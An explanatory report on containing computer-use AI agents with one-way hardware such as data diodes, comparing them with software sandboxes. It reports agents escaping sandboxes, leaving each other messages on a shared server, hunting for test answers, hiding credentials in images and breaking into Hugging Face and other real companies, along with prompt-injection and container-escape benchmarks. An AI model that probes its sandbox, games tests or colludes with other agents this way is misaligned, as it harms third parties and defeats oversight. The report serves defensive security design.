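# Hardware-enforced one-way interfaces as containment for AI agents that operate computers

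## What a computer-use agent is and what its containment must stop

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading its screen and sending keyboard and mouse input. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models that work this way. Because the agent needs no special connector, it can use almost any program a person can, and do much of the damage a person could. Developers therefore confine it, usually in a software sandbox, where only code enforces the limits. Armed forces and nuclear plants protect some of their networks more strictly, with hardware that can physically carry data in only one direction. Whether such hardware would contain an AI agent better than a software sandbox depends on how the agent works and which harms the boundary must stop.

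### The loop of screen and input

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes the cycle. A developer's program sends the model a task, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model replies with requests for actions, such as left-clicking a given pixel, typing some text or taking a screenshot. The program carries out these requests in order and sends back an image of the resulting screen. The model uses the image to decide whether the task needs more steps and, if so, requests more actions. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds. One reply may request several actions, such as clicking on a field, typing into it and taking a screenshot. If one fails, the program skips the rest, because the model planned them assuming the earlier ones would work.

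OpenAI documents the same exchange of screenshots and input, but for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends that the model write a script, which the developer's program then runs to operate the interface. A single script can combine many actions and loops. Scripts also need a connection to the computer that carries more than keystrokes and clicks, which is a problem for any hardware that lets only those through.

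Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, write the loop as equations. At step $t$ the computer is in state $s_t$, and the agent receives only an observation of it, $o_t = \mathrm{obs}(s_t)$, such as a screenshot. The agent chooses an action, $a_t = \mathrm{Generate}(U, H_t, o_t)$, based on the user's instruction $U$, the history $H_t$ and the observation. It then turns the action into commands, $\ell_t = \mathrm{Ground}(a_t, o_t)$. For example, "Type the review into the Description field" becomes a click inside that field followed by the text. Running the commands moves the computer to state $s_{t+1}$, which gives the next observation. The agent uses $o_t$ both to choose the action and to find where on the screen to perform it.

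Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click can log a user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen at its coordinates. A filter that receives only the clicks cannot distinguish between these actions.

### Where the model, the agent's software and the desktop run

The loop runs in three places. The model runs on one set of computers, usually the provider's. The control machine runs the agent's software and issues its actions. The target machine is the computer the agent operates. The model has no direct connection to the target. In Anthropic's design, the developer's application receives each request from the model, translates it into an action, captures the result and returns it to the model.

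On an ordinary desktop, the control machine and the target machine are the same computer. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for Anthropic's desktop product, warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Claude, Anthropic's model, receives whatever is visible on the screen or in the permitted applications, including private documents. The user approves applications one at a time, but an action in an approved application can affect one that the user never approved. For example, clicking a link in an approved mail program can open an unapproved browser. Anthropic can hide the browser window from Claude but cannot stop the link from opening.

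Developers can run the agent's software and the desktop it operates in separate places. In a sample set-up from OpenAI, the software and the key to the developer's OpenAI account stay on the host, while the desktop runs in a container without access to the host's files or credentials, though both are still on one physical computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that cloud sessions run both the agent's loop and any code the agent writes in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, whereas the older local sessions run the loop on the user's device and the code in a virtual machine there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company at first put the loop inside the virtual machine too, but moved it out because any failure of the virtual machine at start-up left the whole product unusable.

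One-way hardware requires a wider split than any of these. The control machine and the target machine must be two physical computers, so that there is a cable between them and a device can restrict what it carries.

### What containment protects, and from what

Four things need protection, and they lie in different places.

- Outside systems need protection from the agent, which could attack them over the network or simply send messages and make purchases that nobody wanted.
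- Secrets on the target machine, such as documents and passwords, need protection from anyone who could receive them through the agent or through the target's own connections.
- The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, need protection from theft, since whoever has them can run a copy without the developer's safeguards.
- The control machine needs protection from a hostile target. It reads everything the target sends back, and it often holds credentials.

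*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists execution integrity alongside confidentiality and authority over files, credentials and networks. This broader requirement means roughly that the agent does what its user asked and nothing else. No boundary around a machine can fully ensure this, because an agent can type the wrong figure into the right form without crossing the boundary.

When the model runs at the provider, its weights are on neither the control machine nor the target, so an attacker starting from the target would have to work back through the control machine and into the provider's systems. Anthropic keeps the infrastructure for its cloud sessions separate from its research and model-training environments. The danger to the weights is greater when a developer tests an unreleased model on its own premises, because the weights are then close on the network to the machine under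 test.

An agent can cause harm simply by making a mistake. Anthropic warns that Claude may invent screen coordinates and sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking. These mistakes can affect a lot because an agent usually inherits all the privileges of the user or machine it controls, which *TClone* (2026) calls ambient authority. *TClone* also found that, across a range of browser and coding tasks, people and agents used only about a quarter of the available system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system) and a tiny share of the files. An agent's mistakes can therefore involve system calls and files that its task doesn't need.

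Harm can also come from prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Choudhary and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The review contains a sentence telling the reader to paste it into the Title field, and the agent may obey. Even an agent that keeps to the Description field may click in the wrong place because of a misleading advertisement nearby. Training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The malicious text can also come through the user. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming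 agent, a harmless-looking prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions.

The remaining cause is a model that pursues its assigned task by forbidden means. Anthropic has seen Claude models, without being asked, escape a sandbox to finish a job, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites the incident as proof of how hard it is to sandbox powerful agents.

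Prasakis built a sandbox for coding agents whose design assumes an adversary with full privileges inside it, however that adversary became hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same assumption and counts the model itself among the possible attackers of the components that confine it. This is the right assumption for designing a boundary, since one that works only against honest mistakes is of little use once an injection succeeds. The cause of the harm still affects the route it takes. An injection reaches the model through the screen image. Stolen data has to get out, either over the target's network or back through that same image. An error needs no extra route, because it consists of permitted keystrokes.

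The usual alternative to containment is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw.

### The barriers

A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the computer. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program inside escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware between virtual machines. According to Stanford's computer security lecture *Isolation*, this design assumes that malware may take over everything inside a virtual machine but cannot get out, which holds only if the hypervisor has no exploitable bugs. Developers often add a network allowlist, which limits the container or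 virtual machine to approved outside addresses.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. It blocks every attack that needs a network, but most systems have to exchange some data, so people carry it across on USB drives. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) calls that practice cumbersome and insecure.

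A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, for instance an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A firewall can also be set to pass traffic one way, but it is software, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can change its rules. A diode is useful only if there is no return path, which is any route by which data can flow against the permitted direction.

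A KVM link is a hardware connection carrying keyboard, video and mouse signals, of the kind that lets an administrator at one desk operate a computer elsewhere. To the target machine it looks like an ordinary monitor and ordinary input devices, which belong to a USB class known as HID, for human interface device. Input travels towards the target and video travels away from it. (The Linux hypervisor of the same initials is unrelated.)

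A cross-domain solution is a system that controls and inspects what passes between networks with different levels of trust, such as a secret network and an unclassified one. Its guard, the part that checks content before it passes, may scan for malware, reject any format it does not recognise, or hold a document until a human reviewer releases it.

These barriers differ in how much has to work correctly for them to hold. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a software boundary depends on several parts, including the host's operating system, the isolation mechanism and the component that permits or rejects actions. A data diode's direction depends on none of that code. This advantage is narrow because a diode controls only which way data flows, and it passes harmful data as readily as harmless data. A boundary's residual attack surface is whatever an attacker can still reach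 when the boundary works as designed. For one-way hardware, that includes all the data allowed to cross.

### Two rules of direction

The theory behind data diodes dates from the 1970s and consists of two models. The Bell–LaPadula model protects secrecy by letting information flow from less secret places to more secret ones but never back. Story and den Besten conclude that if nothing can leave a system, its secrets are safe even after an attacker has taken over the system. The Biba model protects integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with data or programs. If a high-integrity system can receive nothing from less trusted systems, those systems cannot corrupt it.

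A single data diode can keep a computer's data secret or protect it from outside tampering, but not both. For example, a payroll computer that holds everyone's salary might have a diode as its only link to an office computer on the internet. If the diode only lets data into payroll, the salaries cannot reach the office computer even if malware has complete control of payroll, but malware can still come in from the office computer and alter or erase them. If the diode only lets data out of payroll, nothing on the office computer can change the salaries, but malware that reached payroll some other way, such as on a USB drive, can send out the whole list. To get both guarantees, the owner must remove the link altogether, leaving an air gap.

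### Confinement and covert channels

Both rules work only on the routes that someone has listed, and Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, showed how long that list can be. He imagined a customer who runs another party's program on private data and wants to be certain that it passes nothing to the program's owner. He observed that a leak generally leaves no evidence, whereas a program that does its job badly produces wrong results. He called the problem of making an arbitrary program unable to leak "the confinement problem".

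Lampson sorted possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce; his example is the bill for the service, in which the program could hide a few bits of data. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program can change the load on a shared computer, and another program can detect the slowdown. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, single out timing channels, which carry information in the timing of events.

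A side channel is a physical or timing effect, such as a device's power consumption or radio emission, that reveals data unintentionally. In a covert channel, the sender leaks data on purpose. Containment of an AI agent must address both, because malware on the target, or the model itself, could leak data deliberately.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, but he rejected it as "quite impractical". He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance what goes into every legitimate and covert channel, and that the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Where enforcement is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and cap its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue, Steven Lipner replied in a 1975 paper that the Bell–LaPadula rules could deal with storage channels with little overhead,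 but that closing the covert channel appeared to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

An agent's screen feed is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and it can carry a lot of data. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could leak a few bits or tens of bits. A single 1024-by-768-pixel screenshot, one of the sizes Anthropic recommends, holds about 2.4 million bytes before compression, and the agent needs a new one after every few actions.

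Foerster and colleagues tried to do without part of this feed by having a planning model write a complete plan, with branches for whatever might appear, before it saw any of the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and a second, quarantined model still had to look at the screen while the plan ran. An agent that acts and observes needs data to flow in both directions, so a working design with a one-way link has to bring the screen back by another route, such as a second one-way link pointing the opposite way.

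## How software sandboxes have failed with capable agents

One-way hardware is worth using only if software sandboxes fail in ways that it would prevent. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that models under test had broken into real companies' systems from environments that should have been sealed off. The models were taking hacking tests, in which they run commands and write code. Computer-use agents work through the screen, but the risk is much the same because an agent that can use a desktop can usually open a command line on it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent in training that had to set a post on a local social media site to a particular time, although the site had no control for this. The agent explored the machine, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, and used them to take over the machine and change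 the time.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can attack software. During the test, OpenAI switches off the filters that block hacking in its products, so that the score reflects the model's full ability. Each run had its own container with a command line and, depending on the task, a browser or the ability to install software packages. The containers involved in the incident had no direct internet access.

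Installing packages means downloading them, usually from public registries. To keep the containers from contacting these registries directly, OpenAI ran a server inside its network, using JFrog's Artifactory, that fetched packages for them. The server could reach the internet, so an agent that could make it fetch something other than a package would have internet access. Many containers also shared a credential for the server, and agents could write files there, so agents in separate containers could leave each other messages.

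Agents discovered both possibilities in May, during training. On 8 May an agent could not open the documents linked in its task, so it tried to make the server fetch them, and failed. On 12 May another left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet using a flaw that let them send requests through the server. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about network scanning, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. Responders investigating the outage found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flaws they had found and let the tests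 resume on 7 July.

On 8 July agents reached the internet again, this time through a previously unknown flaw in the same server. They were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and used them, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. It took them under 13 hours to go from running code on a single server to controlling machines in several clusters.

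Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems. The agents had escaped a container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, then gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI considers this separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but investigators responding to the alarm found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server in early July without patching the kernel, although the flaw had been public for weeks.

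Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work on a task, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox. A sandbox that holds during ordinary work may therefore fail when the agent is stuck.

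OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym, cut off outbound network access for its research containers and required every workload to run in a small virtual machine. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single container, service or machine. High-risk workloads are not allowed any route to the internet, including an indirect one through another service, but tasks that need web content can use a cache of it. Two independent sets of network controls enforce these limits, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. None of these measures is a one-way link. OpenAI has also extended the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

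Agents have continued to look for ways out of their sandboxes. Green reports that in late September OpenAI paused training of its newest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described another internal model that tried to reach the internet with its own network code after its sandbox's proxy, the program that relays permitted traffic, failed.

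### Escapes through the kernel and the hypervisor

The container escape of 19 July was no surprise. In March 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford had published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for this ability, in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026). In each task, a model gets a command line inside a container and must read a file outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still confined. Each of the 18 tasks contains a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software that starts and configures a single container, and six in the kernel.

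With five attempts at each task, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of all runs, and a typical run cost around a dollar. Smaller models escaped less often, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18% of runs and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The strongest models nearly always solved the easiest tasks, which are mostly configuration mistakes that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. Their success rate was 40% at the middle level of difficulty, and they never solved a task at the two hardest levels. GPT-5.2, although newer than GPT-5, escaped in only 27% of runs. In most of its failures it stopped trying before its budget ran out, so the score depends on whether a model keeps trying as well as on its skill.

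The results were out of date within two months, when Marchand and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, with a budget forty times larger. Mythos Preview escaped at least once on every task. In all 14 runs where it failed, the sandbox had crashed, typically because the model's own exploit broke it. The benchmark can no longer measure how much more capable later models are.

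These scores come from containers with known flaws. The models knew that escape was the goal, nobody was monitoring them, and none of the tasks required a previously unknown flaw. A fully patched and correctly configured container would be harder to escape, but the benchmark's own history suggests that people may not reliably achieve this. During development, models found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended, two of which relied on default login details left in the surrounding virtual machine.

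Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum. In August 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits tested that barrier too. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* counts three escapes by OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber from an ordinary virtual machine, though the first attempt only crashed the host. The model did not escape from Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine, in the time allowed. The tester notes that even giving a virtual machine a display adds code for an agent to attack, and a computer-use agent needs one.

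### Test environments left open by mistake

Most of the other incidents of 2026 did not involve an escape. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All six took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a firm that tests models for several laboratories. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

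The models needed only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. In four runs the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of its production data. In another run Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real but continued, while Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

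Detection was slow here too. The earliest of these runs dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, through a wider search.

Other laboratories described much the same mistake. Willison's *accidental-cyberattacks* (2026), a running collection of cases on his weblog, quotes Meta's explanation that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given its Muse Spark model internet access, which the model used to exploit a flaw at another company. It also quotes OpenAI's account of a test at Irregular in which the fictional target again shared its name with a real site. Google's case dates from May but became public only in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test*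 (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told The Verge that Gemini had guessed credentials for sites "it thought were part of the test" and had stopped in all three instances. Irregular ran that test too, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few of its environments. The incidents at the four laboratories are less independent than they look, because they all occurred in the same firm's environments.

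In a test at the UK AI Security Institute in late July, agents took unsanctioned action online in 19 of 122 attempts, including a sustained effort to get malicious code into somebody's software project. This differs from a sandbox failure because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, with no sandbox between them and the network.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to allow only one connection from the sandbox, to the model's API, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to let the model try to break out under supervision beforehand, and to check that each task is solvable.

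### What held and what failed in Anthropic's products

Products give a different kind of evidence because they run for long periods with ordinary users and outside attackers. Anthropic says the standard isolation tools in its products have been dependable. These tools are hypervisors, the system-call filter seccomp, and gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between a container and the real one. The parts that failed were ones Anthropic had built itself.

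The most serious failure involved Cowork's network allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own servers because Claude cannot run without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through because the address was on the list. As Anthropic puts it, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic had seen the list as a set of safe destinations, and now treats each entry as permission to use everything the destination offers. It fixed this case with a check that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that session.

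Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. Outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in which an attacker's code could run before the user answered. Anthropic now waits for the user's answer before it reads the settings.

Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. The security software that companies use to detect suspicious behaviour on their computers cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these are no substitute for live monitoring. Companies are therefore more likely to respond slowly when something goes wrong.

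### Which failures need a two-way path

The failures fall into five classes, and they depend on two-way traffic to different degrees.

| Class of failure | Examples from 2026 | Does it need a two-way path? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel or hypervisor | The container escape at OpenAI on 19 July; the ordinary virtual machine in the Trail of Bits test | It needs no network. The agent's code and the host share one physical computer. |
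| Permitted network service | OpenAI's package server; the allowlisted address in Cowork | Yes, to explore and attack other systems. An outward path is enough to leak data. |
| Configuration error | The tests at Irregular | Yes, in the reported cases, because the models read the replies from the systems they attacked. |
| Stolen credentials | Exposed logins for Hugging Face | Yes, to log in and read data. An outward path is enough to pass a credential on. |
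| Slow detection | Two months of warning signs at OpenAI; the January incident that Anthropic found in August | No. It gives every other failure more time to do harm. |

The attack on Hugging Face depended on two-way communication. For days, the agents sent requests and used each answer to choose the next request. A link that carried data only one way would make this kind of exploration very difficult, although whether it would have stopped this attack depends on where the link sat. The Cowork leak was simpler because the stolen files travelled only outwards. An ordinary web connection needs replies to open, but a one-way link designed to carry data outwards would have carried the files too.

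Escapes through a kernel or hypervisor need a different remedy. They work because the agent shares a processor and memory with whatever it should not touch. Using a physically separate target machine ends that sharing, whatever kind of cable connects it to the agent's machine. One-way designs provide this separation because they need two machines. A developer could also get it from a second computer and an ordinary network, but would then have to trust the network's software.

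Hardware would not eliminate configuration errors. A mistyped setting cannot reverse a diode, but someone could still bypass it by plugging in a second cable, the physical equivalent of the open connection at Irregular. A person can check the cables by looking at them, though, whereas two companies failed to notice the open connection in the Irregular tests for months.

Data also left through images in the Hugging Face attack, when one group of agents received credentials encoded in an image and decoded them. A screen feed provides the same kind of channel.

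### The case for better software

Several security specialists read the same events as an argument for doing ordinary security properly. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, sees the OpenAI incident as more about containment than about the attacker, and holds that fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Alderson was struck by how poor OpenAI's sandboxing was, and he attributes the slow response to security tools raising so many false alarms that people stop believing them. Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that nobody can tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

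There is a good deal of evidence for this view. OpenAI's agents escaped their container on 19 July through a flaw that was already public. The Irregular incidents required only an open connection. Anthropic's standard isolation tools held, and when the company searched its recent internal tests for escapes, it found none in which a model had broken the boundary of its own sandbox. Firecracker also held throughout Trail of Bits' tests. The firm recommends conventional measures such as installing updates quickly, giving the agent few privileges, monitoring it, limiting how long it runs and starting each task on a clean machine.

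But that advice has to be followed perfectly for a long time. Updates would not have protected the package server on 8 July, because nobody had yet reported the flaw the agents used. Anthropic's search found no broken boundary, but it found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. OpenAI warns that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because environments change quickly and people open gaps by accident. A diode's direction does not depend on code, so it cannot change in this way. The evidence supports hardware as protection against unknown flaws and drifting settings, but it does not show that well-run software must fail.

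Green, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a danger that neither approach removes. He notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that the same behavior over email or shared documents would provide the components of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. A one-way link would pass each message in such a chain because the message would be ordinary permitted content.

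## How a data diode enforces one direction

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two strands of glass, one for each direction. At one end of each strand, a transmitter turns electrical signals into flashes of light, and at the other end a receiver turns them back into electrical signals. A data diode keeps only the strand that runs in the permitted direction. No fibre then connects a transmitter on the receiving side to a receiver on the sending side, so the link cannot carry data back.

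### Inside the device

The Fort Fox diode, from the Dutch company Fox Crypto, is a small aluminium box between two networks. According to van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh's *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (2023), light from the sending network enters the box, where a photocell converts it into an electrical signal. A light source at the other end of the box turns the signal back into light and sends it down a single fibre to the receiving network. The port on the receiving side has no part that can turn incoming light into a signal, so light shone into it has no effect.

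The box contains no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, so an attacker cannot reprogram it. Even malware that controls every computer on the receiving network cannot add the photocell that the sending side would need to receive data.

Story and den Besten built a diode from ordinary parts that cost about $70 in spring 2025. They used two media converters, small boxes that connect a copper network cable to optical fibre, and a splitter, which divides the light from one fibre between two. The first converter's transmitter feeds the splitter. One of the splitter's outputs goes to the second converter's receiver, and the other loops back to the first converter's own receiver, because network equipment normally won't start a link until it detects an incoming signal. Story and den Besten covered the second converter's transmitter with electrical tape.

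That transmitter still works, and software on the receiving computer may be able to make it flash, but no fibre connects it to the sender. Somebody at the device could create a return path by removing the tape and plugging in a fibre, but an attacker who controls only the software could not.

One-way links made from copper wire are harder to trust than optical ones. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways* (2025) points out that an electrical circuit is a loop, which makes one-way flow hard to guarantee. Cutting wires in a network cable can also fail, because modern equipment that finds only one pair of wires may use that pair to send in each direction in turn. Waterfall Security sells optical products, but an engineer can check these points.

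### Why a firewall is different

A firewall controls direction with a rule in its software. Most network programs communicate through TCP, a protocol in which both computers send messages throughout a connection. An administrator can set a firewall so that only computers on the inside may open connections, but data flows both ways once a connection is open, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

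An administrator can set up one-way traffic without a diode by using a protocol that needs no replies and blocking everything that comes back. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance for industrial sites from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts this as the simplest form of one-way traffic and suggests hardware for sites facing greater threats. It says a diode has the advantage that a misconfigured device or network cannot accidentally restore two-way communication. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) adds that firewalls need regular updates and are prone to configuration mistakes, whereas diodes seldom need patching.

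### What breaks when nothing comes back

TCP cannot work across a diode because it requires messages in both directions. It begins with a handshake, an exchange in which both computers agree to communicate. The recipient then acknowledges the data it receives, and the sender retransmits any data not acknowledged. Programs that use a diode therefore rely on UDP, a simpler protocol that does not require a reply.

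Even UDP usually needs a reply before it can start, because a computer on a local network finds another's hardware address by sending a request and waiting for the reply. No reply can come back across a diode, so an administrator has to enter the address by hand, or the program has to send its packets to every device on the link.

Most existing software is written for TCP, so a diode usually has a proxy on each side, a program that stands in for the other end of the connection. Chan and Zhou describe this process in four steps for equipment in a power grid.

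1. A device on the sending side opens an ordinary TCP connection to the first proxy, which completes the handshake and acknowledges the data as if it were the real recipient.
2. Another program repackages the data for the one-way link, and may encrypt it or add error correction.
3. A matching program on the far side unpacks the data.
4. The second proxy opens its own TCP connection to the real recipient and delivers the data. It passes none of the recipient's replies back.

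The two sides can use different protocols, according to *Profil de protection d'une diode industrielle et de ses guichets* (2015) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. Proxies can also copy whole databases. In Waterfall Security's products, software logs in to a database on the protected side, retrieves all new data, sends it through the one-way hardware and updates an identical database on the other side. Office staff can then query the copy as often as they like without sending anything to the original.

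Proxies let ordinary programs work across a data diode, but the acknowledgement a sending program receives comes from the first proxy, so it doesn't confirm that the data reached the final recipient. If a control machine sent keystrokes this way, it could not confirm that the target machine had received them without a view of the target's screen.

### Sending everything twice

A receiver behind a diode cannot ask the sender to resend a lost packet, so the sender has to include redundant data from the start. The simplest method is to send everything more than once.

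Suppose a sender divides its data into blocks of 100 packets, the link loses one packet in 1,000 at random, and a block is useless unless all its packets arrive. If the sender transmits each block once, the chance of losing a block is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If the sender transmits it twice, a packet is missing only when both copies fail, which has a probability of $0.001^2$, or one in a million. The chance of losing the block falls to

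$$1-(1-0.001^2)^{100} \approx 0.01\%.$$

With three copies it is about 0.00001%, or one block in ten million.

This calculation assumes that losses are independent. For a single link, the Gilbert-Elliott model is generally better, according to *The Effect of Erasure Coding on the Burstiness of Packet Loss* (2019). In that model, the link switches between a good state, where it loses few packets, and a bad state, where it loses many. *Adding Forward Erasure Correction to QUIC* (2018) uses the same model and recommends testing error correction against long bursts of loss, since short ones can make a method look better than it is.

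Suppose the link still loses one packet in 1,000 on average, but always in runs of 150. A run begins about once in every 150,000 packets. The losses fall on fewer blocks, so a block sent once fails only about 0.17% of the time. But if the second copy immediately follows the first, a single run can remove the same packet from both. Sending the block twice then reduces the failure rate only to about 0.10%, which is ten times the figure from the simple calculation. Leaving a gap between the copies works much better, because no single run could remove both copies of a packet if they were sent 200 packets apart.

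Sending everything twice also doubles the traffic, while forward error correction adds less. The sender calculates extra packets from a group of data packets, and the receiver uses them to rebuild any that are missing. With 32 extra packets for every 128 data packets, which adds 25% to the traffic, a standard code can recover the whole group from any 128 of the 160. It can't do so if a burst of losses removes 33 or more.

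### What Story and den Besten measured

Story and den Besten tested these methods on their $70 diode, connecting it first to two small PCs running Linux and then to two Apple Mac minis. In each trial they sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and counted the transfer as a success only if the received data matched exactly. They ran 10,000 trials of each configuration. They focused on settings that need no administrator rights, so that the results would also be useful for phones.

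In a test to find out why packets go missing, a minimal program with no error correction recorded every packet sent and received. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer, which then discarded them. An operating system keeps arriving packets in a buffer until a program reads them. If the program reads too slowly, the buffer fills up and the system drops whatever comes next. Of 400,000 transfers, 18,484 failed, and all but eight of those failures involved this kind of overflow. Other causes accounted for the loss of only about one packet in 50 million.

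The losses came in clusters, as in the second calculation above. On the Macs, each failed transfer with the best buffer setting lost between 13 and 80 packets in a row. On Linux, one of the rare losses from another cause involved 109 packets close together.

Because the receiving program caused the failures, changes to it helped most. A single-threaded program, which stopped reading from the network whenever it wrote data out, succeeded in only 32.62% of transfers at 500 megabits per second. With a second thread to do the writing, it succeeded every time. The single-threaded program succeeded in 99.61% of transfers at full speed, so sending more slowly was not always safer. On Linux, larger packets also helped because the program had fewer of them to handle. On the Macs, a larger buffer raised the success rate from zero to 100% in one configuration.

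Story and den Besten then tested three existing open-source programs and wrote their own, pydiode. By default, pydiode sends each block of 100 packets twice, so up to 100 packets in a row can be lost without losing data. The longest run of lost packets on Linux was slightly longer than that. The main results on Linux are below.

| Program | Configuration | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
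|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | No reliability options | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | No error correction, full speed | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 32 extra packets per 128, limited to 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% extra data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% extra data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| Minimal program | No error correction, limited to 500 Mbit/s | 100% | 2.45 s |
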